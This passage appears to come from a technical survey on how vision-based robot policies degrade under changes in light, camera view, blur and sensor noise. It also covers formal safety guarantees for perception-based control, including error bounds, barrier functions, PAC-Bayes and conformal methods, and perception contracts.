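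The ranking of the six groups is fragile, and Cherepanov and colleagues warn against treating it as universal. They chose the 34 pairs after a pilot sweep with the same kind of network, deliberately keeping some severe changes and some mild ones, so a different selection would have given different averages. They also report the best value each measure reached at any point in training, separately for each configuration. An engineer who can't test in the new environment can't pick the best version for it, so losses in practice would probably be larger. The experiments cover only one simple game, with stylised changes and no change of camera angle.

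### Light, camera angle and blur in a simulated kitchen

Wang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, on four household tasks in simulation, such as rinsing a sink and stacking bowls in a cabinet. They ran 20 episodes of each task in normal conditions, then repeated every episode with one factor changed at three strengths. The robot succeeded in 59 of the 80 episodes in normal conditions.

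| Change | Successes, mild | Successes, medium | Successes, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reduced to 80, 60 and 40 per cent | 58 | 61 | 57 |
| External camera turned by up to 2, 6 and 10 degrees | 59 | 44 | 48 |
| Blur with a width setting of 1, 2 and 4 | 44 | 18 | 0 |

Blur has the clearest effect, but the comparison with camera angle isn't quite even. The blur affected every camera, whereas the turn affected only the external one, so the robot still had a familiar view from its wrist. The slight recovery between 6 and 10 degrees is a difference of only four episodes and may be chance.

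At 40 per cent light, ten episodes that had succeeded now failed and eight that had failed now succeeded, so the total number of successes fell by only two. Because the paired runs used the same random seeds, these changes show that the darker images did alter the robot's actions.

The robot succeeded in 44 episodes with the medium camera turn and in 44 with the mild blur, but it failed at somewhat different points. Among the episodes that newly failed, it missed even the first step in 4 of 21 with the camera turn and in 8 of 22 with the mild blur. With the strongest blur, it missed the first step in all 59. A policy that can't find the object fails at once, while one with a small position error may get through the easy steps first.

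These results concern one policy and four tasks. Wang and colleagues started with 16 tasks and kept the four in which the robot succeeded at least 12 times out of 20. They also tried two other policies, which had one and two successes in 40 attempts, too few to measure a loss. The screening successes for the four chosen tasks also totalled 59, so any luck that helped a task qualify would make the later losses look slightly too large.

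### Camera views and wrist cameras

Much more data exist for LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,030 altered versions of these tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), 5,418 of them change only the images, by altering the camera view, lighting, background or image noise. The rest change the robot's starting pose, the arrangement of objects or the wording of the instruction.

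The official total averages over all of these, so a model can score well overall despite a weakness in one of them. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) has a total of 87.8 per cent, among the highest so far, but succeeds in only 60.9 per cent of the tasks with a changed camera view. The scores below, in per cent, come from Fei and colleagues, *Leap-VLA* (2026) and *Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Which* built W³H-VLA by adding depth and shape information to π0.5. Only the model in the last row trained on altered scenes from the benchmark's own generator.

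| Model | Unaltered tasks | Camera view | Light | Background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| Leap-VLA | – | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 89.6 |
| W³H-VLA | 98.9 | 79.1 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 90.2 |
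| OpenVLA-OFT after varied training | – | 92.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 |

New light and backgrounds lower the scores of the best recent models by only a few points, while a new camera view still lowers them by about 20. The camera changes are large, though. They move the external camera to as much as twice its original distance, move it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turn it by 2 to 10 degrees.

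As in the kitchen tests, the wrist camera stays where it was, and this explains much of the difference between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's picture with a black one, three models that use both cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of tasks. With both pictures black, success fell almost to zero. The wrist camera also seems to help when the light changes, because it sees the object up close. OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, fails in nearly all tasks with altered light.

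*Leap-VLA* shows the opposite pattern, losing much more performance when the light or background changes than when the camera view does. Its developers suggest that the model relies on geometry and motion but is fitted too closely to the colours and brightness of its training images. Which parameter reduces performance most therefore depends partly on the model.

Results for the same model can differ widely between papers. Fei and colleagues list π0 at 13.8 per cent for changed camera views, while Zhang and colleagues list it at 61.0 per cent, probably because the two groups used different trained versions. Differences of a few points between tables from different papers therefore mean little.

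The last row of the table shows that the altered images still contain most of what the robot needs. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its success rate with changed camera views rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) achieves a similar result by estimating the camera's position and warping the picture back towards the familiar view. This system failed in 101 of the 1,599 camera tasks. In 49 of those failures, the software had applied an accurate estimate, and 38 of the 49 came from the widest camera moves, where warping distorts the picture most. The policy had also trained on comparable views, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of warping.

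### Two changes at once

A real environment rarely changes in only one respect. Let s be the success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If each change removed a fixed share of the successes regardless of the other, then

s₁₂ / s = (s₁ / s) × (s₂ / s)

For example, if a moved camera preserves 60 per cent of successes and image noise preserves 80 per cent, together they should preserve 48 per cent. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each of six changes and for each pair of them. Their statistic is negative exactly when s₁₂ is below the value in this formula, and it was consistently negative. Tests of one change at a time therefore overestimate success under combined changes, at least for this model. Two of the six changes moved the robot or the objects, so the finding isn't only about images.

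### Blurred images and faulty joint readings

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the 40 original tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 runs. It compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one with the same task and seed. Averaged over the three strengths, π0.5 kept 77 per cent of its normal success when the brightness or shadows changed, but only 34 per cent with motion blur or an unfocused lens. At the strongest motion blur it kept 0.5 per cent. This agrees with the kitchen tests, although changes in light reduced π0.5's success much more here than in the previous table. The two benchmarks alter the light in different ways and by different amounts.

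Covering part of the picture was the most damaging disturbance, and it reduced every model's success. On average the models kept 33 per cent of their normal success, and the best kept only 44 per cent. The effect of motion blur varied much more, with models keeping between 2 and 69 per cent. A plausible reason is that blur leaves information in the picture that some models have learned to use, while covering part of it removes that information for every model.

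Chen and colleagues also disturbed the readings a robot uses to locate its own arm. Noise in the measured position of the gripper reduced the models' success to 39 per cent of normal on average. Removing the arm's readings altogether affected the models very differently. At the strongest setting, three models kept 7 per cent or less of their normal success, while the other four, including π0.5, were about as successful as at the mild setting.

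Sensor noise can also be more harmful than numerically equal noise in the motors. Wibowo and colleagues compiled results for a simulated running robot whose policy receives its state as numbers instead of pictures. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the total reward from 5,751 to 901 when it affected the readings, and to 3,790 when it affected the actions. The comparison is only rough, because noise of the same numerical size isn't necessarily an equally serious fault in readings and in actions.

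### When the best method depends on the change

A method that works well with new colours may work badly with a new camera view. The clearest example comes from Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic hand. Wibowo and colleagues compiled published success rates for six learning methods that use camera images. The colour tests changed the background, the objects and the table, and the camera tests changed the camera's position, direction and field of view. Both are observation shifts when θ is separate from the state.

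| Method | Training | New colours, easy | New colours, hard | New camera view, easy | New camera view, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 65% | 60% | 71% | 16% |
| SRM | 67% | 59% | 37% | 61% | 13% |
| SGQN | 89% | 62% | 32% | 73% | 51% |
| SVEA | 51% | 42% | 23% | 42% | 10% |
| CURL | 86% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 61% | 23% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 61% | 22% |

PIE-G is clearly the best method in the hard colour test, but in the hard camera test it falls behind SGQN and even behind CURL and VRL3, which fail completely with new colours. A developer who tested only colours would pick PIE-G, which is the wrong method for a robot whose camera might move. VRL3 fails with new colours despite having the highest training score, so a high training score does not guarantee success with new colours.

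The training figures are again estimates from graphs, but the change in ranking depends only on the test scores.

### Moved robots and moved objects

Robustness benchmarks often include tests that move the robot or the objects. These tests also change the camera image, but they do so by changing the state x, not the feature map. A robot that fails such a test may have estimated the new positions correctly but not learned what to do there.

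In the kitchen tests, Wang and colleagues shifted and turned the robot's base before it started. With typical shifts of 2, 5 and 10 centimetres along each direction and typical turns of 2, 5 and 10 degrees, successes fell from 59 out of 80 to 53, 47 and 38 respectively. The two larger changes had more effect than any dimming of the light. Counting these failures as visual would understate how well the robot's vision works.

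Moving the robot's arm to a new starting pose was among the most harmful changes that Fei and colleagues tested. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 22 per cent of these tasks before the varied training that helped so much with camera views, and in only 30 per cent after it. Newer models do better, and W³H-VLA succeeds in 82 per cent of tasks with a changed starting pose. Adding extra objects to the table made little difference to several of the models that Fei and colleagues tested, but moving the target object lowered success considerably. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where the target usually is.

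### Which changes cost most

In the robot simulations, blur, covered images and large changes of camera view generally reduce performance the most, while new light or backgrounds usually have little effect on recent models. The platform game shows nearly the opposite pattern, with image filters and lighting effects doing the most harm. Its network learned from scratch, in most cases from a single visual configuration, whereas most of the robot models had already trained on large, varied image collections. Prior training doesn't fully explain the difference, because OpenVLA had it too and still failed when the light changed. The game's filters are also extreme, and its success threshold turns small delays into failures.

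None of these experiments put the parameters on a common scale. A camera turn of 6 degrees is neither larger nor smaller than a 40 per cent reduction in light. An engineer needs to know how much performance drops over the range that each parameter will cover in use. If a camera sits on a rigid mount and the building has large windows, light may deserve more testing than camera angle, even for a model more sensitive to the angle.

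### Dim light on a real robot

Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a real humanoid robot in dim light in *HAF-VLA*. The robot had to pick up a box from a bed, walk to a table and put it down, and it earned partial credit for each stage. The researchers ran their own model and π0.5 ten times in each condition. Dim light lowered their model's score from 86.7 to 83.3 per cent and π0.5's from 70 to 60 per cent.

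All the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so the first loss is one step on the scale and the second is three. With ten runs per condition, either loss could be due to chance. Moving the table by 30 centimetres, which changes the state, lowered the scores more, by 13.3 points for their model and 30 for π0.5. This matches the simulations, in which changing positions usually reduces performance more than changing the light.

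The agreement is weak evidence that simulated losses predict real ones. The real test used a different robot, task and measure of success from the simulated tests, and Gu and colleagues don't specify how dim the room was. A direct check would test the same policy under the same dimming in a simulator and in a real room.

The way cameras work is another reason to expect real darkness to impair a robot more than simulated darkness. In the kitchen simulation, reducing the light darkens the picture but leaves it equally sharp. A real camera in a dim room may lengthen its exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or amplify its signal, which adds noise. The kitchen robot succeeded almost as often when the light was cut to 40 per cent, but even the mildest blur reduced its successes from 59 to 44.

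## Safety guarantees and what they assume about the environment

An experiment measures performance only in the conditions tested. A safety guarantee is a proof that a system will stay within set limits whenever certain assumptions hold, including in untested situations. For a controller that works from images, one of these assumptions must relate new images to the training images.

In 2019, Dean and colleagues proved what they believe was the first such guarantee for a vision-based control system. It applies to systems with known linear dynamics. Two inequalities in the proof express the mutual dependence described earlier, in which accurate perception keeps the system near its training states and staying near those states keeps perception accurate.

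### Two inequalities

The inequalities use four numbers:

- R is the largest perception error at any training state.
- S, the slope, limits how fast the error can grow with distance from a training state.
- F is the loop's sensitivity. Perception errors no larger than 1 can move the state by at most F.
- a is the planned deviation, the farthest the system would get from its training states if perception were perfect.

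Let E be the largest perception error during a run and d the largest distance from the training states. Then

E ≤ S d + R

d ≤ a + F E

Substituting the second line into the first gives E ≤ Sa + SFE + R. If SF is less than 1, this rearranges to

E ≤ (Sa + R) / (1 − SF)

and the distance satisfies

d ≤ (a + FR) / (1 − SF)

If SF is 1 or more, an error can move the system far enough to allow an even larger error, and the inequalities set no limit.

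The slope bound holds only within some radius r of the training states, so the bound on d must not exceed r. Solving for F gives the condition that the controller has to meet:

F ≤ (1 − a/r) / (S + R/r)

The argument is not circular, even though it uses the radius r to prove that the system stays within r of the training states, because the state at each step depends only on earlier perception errors. If those errors were all within the bound, the system is still within r, so the next error is within the bound too.

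The paper gives the error bound as (a + R) / (1 − SF), omitting the S in front of a. The proof starts from E ≤ Sd + R, and substituting the bound on d gives (Sa + R) / (1 − SF). The printed bound is too small when the slope is above 1. It still holds for slopes below 1 but is larger than necessary.

The earlier loop, x_next = 1.1x − 0.6 × estimate, shows how cautious the condition is. With perfect perception, x halves at every step. A constant error of 1 therefore moves x by at most 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + …, or 1.2, so F is 1.2 and S must be below about 0.83. If the map returns Gx instead of x, the error is (G − 1)x and its slope is the size of G − 1. The theorem therefore covers values of G from 0.17 to 1.83, but the loop is stable from 0.17 to 3.5. The upper limit is too strict because the theorem uses only the size of the error and so treats overestimates like underestimates. Dean and colleagues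 prove that, for a class of systems, no weaker condition would work for every error function with slope S.

An engineer can lower F by choosing a controller that reacts less to its measurements, but that controller follows the planned path less closely, a tradeoff similar to the one in the theorem on accuracy and robustness. To estimate S, the engineer collects extra samples around each training state, takes the steepest slope among them and adds a margin. The number of samples needed for a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

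Dean and colleagues tested the method in CARLA with images from a simulated dashboard camera. The vehicle had to follow a repeating path, and its motion was simpler than a real car's because the controller directly set its acceleration in each of two directions. One perception map was a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and the other was a program that compared each picture with about 200 reference images taken from known positions. In 200 runs of each controller, those designed with the condition on F stayed near the training data, while standard controllers designed without it drifted away until perception failed. The training images came from around the same path, and the researchers describe no change of light or weather for the test.

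### Adding a shift to the theorem

The first inequality compares the error at the current state with the error at a nearby training state. It assumes that the same feature map produced both images, so that only the state differs between them, but this is no longer true at dusk.

Let θ₀ be the training environment and θ the new one. The new perception error is the old error plus the change in the estimate at the same state:

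p(φ_θ(x)) − Cx = [p(φ_θ₀(x)) − Cx] + [p(φ_θ(x)) − p(φ_θ₀(x))]

The first bracket is at most Sd + R in size. Let D be the largest size of the second bracket over all states the system might reach. Then E ≤ Sd + R + D, and R + D replaces R in every formula. Similarly, Dean and colleagues note that many of their results also cover image noise that changes the perception map's output by a bounded amount, such as random pixel noise and small covered patches.

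With S = 0.5, F = 1, a = 0.2 and R = 0.05, the error in the training environment is at most 0.3 and the distance from the training states is at most 0.5. A shift of D = 0.2 raises these bounds to 0.7 and 0.9. Each grows by 0.4, twice the shift, because the loop amplifies the shift. The slope bound now has to hold out to a distance of 0.9. If the engineer checked it only to 0.6, the guarantee no longer applies.

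Measuring D at every reachable state would be a lot of work. A more practical test is to put the system in its training states in the new environment and measure the errors there. The formulas must then use the slope of the error in the new environment, which can differ from S.

| Environment | Slope | Largest error at training states | Bound on error | Bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
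| Larger errors at training states | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Steeper slope | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| Slope of 1 or more | ≥ 1 | any | none | none |

The car with the refitted camera has a constant extra error of 0.3 metres, so D is 0.3 and the slope stays the same. Mirroring the picture changes the slope instead, because the estimate becomes −x and the error becomes −2x. The slope has size 2, so there is no bound when F is 1. The error is zero when the car is centred, so a technician who tested only in the middle of the lane would find nothing wrong.

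More training data from the old environment can reduce R but not D. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) calculate how quickly more data help when the feature map is fixed. They collect T samples spread evenly over the states and bound the error at every state in the region. The resulting bound on lost tracking performance shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p + 4)), where p is the number of state dimensions that affect the image. When p = 2, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

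They bound the error at every state because a low average error doesn't guarantee safety. In their counterexample, an unstable system has a perception map that is exact throughout an interval except at one point, where it returns zero, so the average error over the interval is zero. Yet a reference path through that point can take the system to the edge of the interval, after which its state diverges.

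### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Some guarantees take a bound on perception error as given and build a safety margin from it. They often use a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. A safety filter then permits an action only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant (in the general theory, α can be a function). With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 20 centimetres. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one that the ordinary controller wants.

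If the robot overestimates its distance from the wall, it may approach too fast. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore tighten the condition. If ε is an upper bound on the perception error, the filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α h + ε (c₁ + c₂ |u|)

where the filter computes h and its rate of change from the estimated state. The constants c₁ and c₂ measure how fast the terms of the original condition can vary with the state, and |u| is the size of the action. For the robot and the wall, c₁ is α and c₂ is zero. If ε is 0.3 metres, the permitted speed at an estimated distance of 2 metres drops from 1 to 0.85 metres per second. The robot comes to rest at an estimated distance of 0.3 metres, so its true distance is at least zero.

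Suppose dusk raises the largest overestimate to half a metre, but ε stays at 0.3. The filter still permits forward motion when the robot touches the wall, because the estimated distance is then half a metre. The margin protects the robot only if ε also covers errors in the new environment. The theorem also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, so it doesn't cover sensors that lose information about the state.

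Increasing ε to cover every environment isn't always possible either, because a large margin may leave no permitted action. For each state, Dean, Taylor and colleagues derive a limit on ε below which a permitted action always exists. (The next section describes perception contracts, which use tolerable errors to search for safe environments.) A common workaround is to let the filter violate the condition with a large penalty, which keeps the controller running but gives up the strict guarantee.

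In a simulation, a Segway had to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits. When a constant 0.2 was subtracted from the measured tilt, the standard filter let the Segway leave the safe region, while the robust filter, which includes the margin, kept it inside. A second test replaced the direct measurement with a perception map trained on 800 images from a fixed virtual camera. With ε at 0.2, the robust filter again kept the Segway safe and the standard filter did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the theorem allows, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this result.

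The margin can depend on the current image, and a later section covers methods that adjust it while the system runs.

### VISION-SLS and recalibration

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear systems with large camera images. SLS stands for system level synthesis, a method Dean and colleagues also used in 2019. It directly designs how the control loop responds to disturbances, including how sensitive the loop is to perception error.

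The perception part starts with DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large general collection of pictures. A smaller network learns to reduce DINOv2's output to a few numbers that match a linear function of the state. The researchers then compare these numbers with the linear function on images with known states, and fit a polynomial that lies above nearly all the errors. This polynomial is the calibrated error bound, and its value can differ from place to place. An optimiser chooses a path and feedback gains together, so that every state the system could reach under the assumed disturbances satisfies the safety constraints.

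A bound that varies with position lets the planner avoid places where the camera's view is poor. In a simulated car park, a dark patch hid part of an overhead camera's view, and the planner steered the car around it. The car violated a constraint in 1.6 per cent of 750 runs, compared with 6.5 per cent for a controller that planned as if perception were perfect.

Some violations are expected because the guarantee depends on a bound that errors occasionally exceed. At 500 random test states, the bound covered 91 per cent of errors when calibrated with 50 points and 99 per cent when calibrated with 500. Covering 99 per cent of readings is a weaker guarantee than covering 99 per cent of runs. A car park run has 30 steps, so if each reading independently had a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, about a quarter of runs would include at least one such reading. Real errors are probably correlated,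 however, and not every excess leads to a violation. The implementation also leaves out the error from approximating the nonlinear dynamics, although the theory includes it.

In the hardware test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, drove through an office to a point 3 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the side, avoiding furniture with the help of its onboard camera. The researchers had trained its perception map on 1,096 images under varying light. A constant error bound of 0.05 covered 99.8 per cent of the errors along the path. The robot completed three runs and stayed within the calculated limits in all of them. Three runs are very few, since a robot that failed 60 per cent of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

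Leeman and colleagues state that the bound is most reliable near the conditions of its calibration data, and that in a new environment the engineer needs to recalibrate the bound but not retrain the whole system. Recalibration measures the combined effect of R, D and any change in slope in the earlier inequalities. It requires new images with known states, and the planner has to find a new path under the new bound. If perception has become much worse, a safe path may not exist. The coverage figures for 50 and 500 points come from the original car park, so they show that calibration needs little data but don't test a move to another place.

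### Guarantees over a distribution of environments

The guarantee in PAC-Bayes control, the work by Majumdar and colleagues, needs no bound on perception error. It treats each environment as a random draw from a distribution 𝒟. An engineer samples N environments, runs candidate policies in each, and gives every run a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The result is a probability distribution P over policies, from which the robot draws one. Before seeing the data, the engineer also has to fix a starting distribution P₀. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of environments,

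average cost over 𝒟 ≤ average cost in the N environments + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much P differs from P₀. The last term penalises policies fitted too closely to the sample, and it shrinks as N grows. N is the number of environments, not images. The theorem applies only when N is at least eight, so a hundred thousand pictures of one road at noon are not enough, because they give N = 1.

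Majumdar and colleagues simulated a ground robot that used a depth sensor to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. With 1,000 training environments and δ at 0.01, they guaranteed an average collision rate of at most 12.1 per cent, and the rate measured in 100,000 new environments was about 8.8 per cent. With 100 training environments, the guarantee was 17.8 per cent and the actual rate was 8.7 per cent. They also applied the method to a small drone and guaranteed that it would avoid collisions in at least 88.6 per cent of environments on average. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. Its policy used a simulated depth sensor, so the flights didn't test how a real sensor's readings change with the surroundings.

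Conformal prediction can give a similar guarantee for perception error. Suppose an engineer has 99 rooms and works out the smallest safety margin that would have been enough in each. If a new room comes from the same distribution, the margin it needs is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds the 90th smallest of the original 99 is at most 10 per cent.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a walking robot that has to avoid furniture. A pretrained network draws boxes around the objects it detects. For each calibration room, the researchers calculate how much they must enlarge the boxes to cover every object completely from the worst viewpoint. This makes the bound hold whatever route the robot takes, so state drift can't invalidate it. In practice, the researchers check a fixed set of viewpoints because they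 can't check them all.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every setting. When the researchers calibrated on the average over viewpoints instead, the rate exceeded the limit at every setting. The calibration method matters because the planner's choices determine which viewpoints the robot has.

Other conformal methods apply to single observations. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, calculate a set of states for each observation that contains the true state with a chosen probability. A "shield" then uses these sets to restrict the agent's actions. Their case study is a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, build conformal bounds on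 the estimation error into the controller itself. Leeman and colleagues report that this method was safe in 93 per cent of runs on a small racing car with lidar, while their own method was safe in all runs in the same setting.

### Environments that the sample leaves out

A bound on the average failure rate still allows a controller to fail every time in a rare type of environment. Suppose 2 per cent of roads are snowy and a car crashes on every one of them. Those crashes add only 0.02 to the average failure rate, well within a guarantee of 0.121. If a type of environment has a share q of the distribution, the guarantee limits the failure rate within that type only to 0.121/q. This limit is 24 per cent for a type that makes up half of all environments, and it exceeds 100 per cent, and so rules nothing out, for any type with a share below 12.1 per cent.

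If the distribution contains no snow, the average doesn't include the failure rate on snow. The conformal guarantee has the same gap. If it allows missed obstacles in 10 per cent of rooms, those could all be rooms with glass tables, and if no calibration room could have had a glass table, the guarantee doesn't cover such rooms.

Unlike PAC-Bayes control, which covers many feature maps but only on average, the theorem of Dean and colleagues covers the worst case near the training states for a single feature map.

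### Allowing for a bounded shift

Majumdar and colleagues also extend their guarantee to a new distribution 𝒟′, provided its divergence KL(𝒟′‖𝒟) is at most a known number B. Then

average cost over 𝒟′ ≤ B + ln(average of e^cost over 𝒟)

If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and at most 7 per cent of runs in the original distribution end in a collision, the average of e^cost is at most 1 + 1.718 × 0.07. With B at 0.0819, the bound is 0.196.

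They tested this by increasing the radius of the simulated cylinders by an average of 11 centimetres, which corresponds to a B of 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, they guaranteed a collision rate of at most 19.7 per cent for any shift of that size. The actual rate with the wider cylinders was about 8 per cent. The guarantee for the original distribution, with no allowance for a shift, was a collision rate of at most 7.0 per cent.

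With B at 0.0819, the bound still holds if snowy roads increase from 1 per cent of all roads to about 7 per cent. But if the original distribution had no snowy roads, adding even a few makes the divergence infinite and the bound useless. The engineer also has to know B, which Majumdar and colleagues could calculate because they had programmed both distributions.

The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust versions of conformal prediction that allow for a difference between simulation and reality. A simple version uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.05, a 90 per cent guarantee becomes at least 85 per cent. Unlike the divergence, this distance can be used when some environments are new, because the reduced guarantee allows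 for failure in all of them. If 5 per cent of a car's roads are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the guarantee loses at most 5 percentage points. If the car moves to a country where every road is of a new kind, the distance is 1 and the guarantee falls to zero.

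## Finding the environments in which a system is safe

The guarantees described so far start from a known environment or distribution of environments and show how the loop will behave there. To search for safe environments, an engineer instead starts from the controller, works out which perception errors the loop can tolerate, and then looks for environments where the errors stay within those limits. Hsieh and colleagues hoped to derive a lane-keeping car's operating domain this way.

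### The estimates that a loop can tolerate

Take the loop x_next = 1.1x − 0.6 × estimate again, and suppose that x must stay between −1 and 1. The next state stays in that range exactly when

(1.1x − 1) / 0.6 ≤ estimate ≤ (1.1x + 1) / 0.6

At x = 0, any estimate from −1.67 to 1.67 will do. At x = 1, the estimate must be between 0.17 and 3.5, so it can be up to 2.5 too high but only 0.83 too low.

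Now let the environment determine a gain G and an offset b, so that the estimate is Gx + b. The condition holds for every x in the range if it holds at both ends, which requires

|b| ≤ G − 0.17 and |b| ≤ 3.5 − G

These two inequalities describe all the safe environments. The loop tolerates an offset of up to 0.83 at the correct gain of 1, but only up to 0.33 at half that gain.

The intervals in this example form a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible estimates and meets two conditions:

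- Conformance: in every allowed environment, the estimate at x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system meets its safety requirement even if the estimate at each step can be anything in M(x).

Together, the conditions imply that the real loop is safe, by the same step-by-step argument as in Dean and colleagues' theorem. Conformance must hold at every state the system reaches, but a rough outer limit on those states is enough to start with.

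Engineers can check the two conditions separately, which is the main practical benefit. They need labelled images but no controller to check conformance, and the controller and the dynamics but no images to check correctness.

### The DaRePC algorithm

Nobody can write a neural network's estimate as a formula like Gx + b, so Li and colleagues fit the contract to data with an algorithm called DaRePC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts). The engineer supplies a set of starting states, a range of environments, the region the system must stay in at each time, and a nominal environment in which the system works from at least one of those states.

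1. Sample states and environments at random, render the images, and record the network's estimates.
2. Fit the contract. One regression gives the centre of M(x) for each state, and a second gives a radius that covers a chosen share of the samples.
3. Compute an outer bound on the states that the system can reach at each time if the estimates can be anything in M(x).
4. Compare this bound with the safe region. If it stays inside at all times, these starting states pass. If it lies completely outside at some time, return the starting states and environments as a counterexample. If it lies partly outside, split the set of starting states in two, remove environments in which the estimates were far from the truth, and go back to step 1.

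If every set of starting states passes, the algorithm returns the remaining environments and their contract. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithm always ends with a contract or a counterexample. The assumptions include that the contract approaches the network's actual estimates as the environments approach the nominal one, and that the system is not exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

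The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average over random samples can be from the true average. Let p̂ be the share of n samples that lie in the contract, and p the probability that a new sample does. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

To make the gap between them at most ε, the engineer needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a gap of 1 per cent and a failure probability of 0.1 per cent, this is 6.908 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. Halving the gap requires four times as many, but reducing the failure probability to 0.01 per cent requires only a third more.

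The inequality strictly applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but DaRePC fits the contract to those same samples. Checking the final contract on fresh samples would remove the problem, though it probably makes little difference with tens of thousands of samples.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues first applied the algorithm to a simulated aircraft with perception software intended for actual use. A network finds known runway points in the camera image, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft descends at 3 degrees and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or abandon the landing.

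The simulator varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as the nominal value, and the angle of a spotlight that represented the sun from about −6 to 34 degrees. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm returned a set of environments and a contract that covered 92.4 per cent of the samples; the target was 90 per cent plus the 1 per cent gap. The aircraft stayed in the boxes in all 30 simulated landings with random conditions from this set, but left them in 8 of 10 landings with conditions from outside it. An environment has to be safe from every starting state to qualify, so the aircraft can stay in the boxes during a single landing even in an environment that was rightly excluded.

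The set has an irregular shape. The algorithm removed many environments with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region with ambient light close to nominal, between 0.95 and 1.1, and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees. Glare in this region makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles but with ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, perception is reliable because the sun makes up for the dim surroundings. An engineer who varied only the ambient light would probably have ruled out these dim conditions.

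Which environments are safe also depends on where the aircraft starts. In the first analysis, it started at a height of 118 to 122 metres. When Li and colleagues widened this range to 100 to 140 metres and allowed more variation in the distance to the runway, DaRePC returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from those starting states and environments failed.

The proof by Li and colleagues guarantees safety only when every perception estimate lies in the contract. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6 per cent of about 30,000 estimates did, but an average of 14 per landing did not. One of the 30 aircraft left the computed set of reachable states, although it remained in the safe region. Thirty landings are also too few to establish a low failure rate.

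### Flying a drone through gates

In the second study, a drone flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation of the researchers' laboratory, with adjustable fog and darkness. Its perception software, the same as on the real drone, is a particle filter. It keeps many guesses about the drone's position, moves them according to the drone's dynamics, and gives more weight to those that match the current image.

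This software was so sensitive to the conditions that Li and colleagues required the contract to cover only 70 per cent of estimates. With a gap of 2 per cent and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula gives 5,756 samples. After 23 rounds, the algorithm returned a roughly round region around the clear, bright nominal environment. All 20 simulated flights inside the region were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

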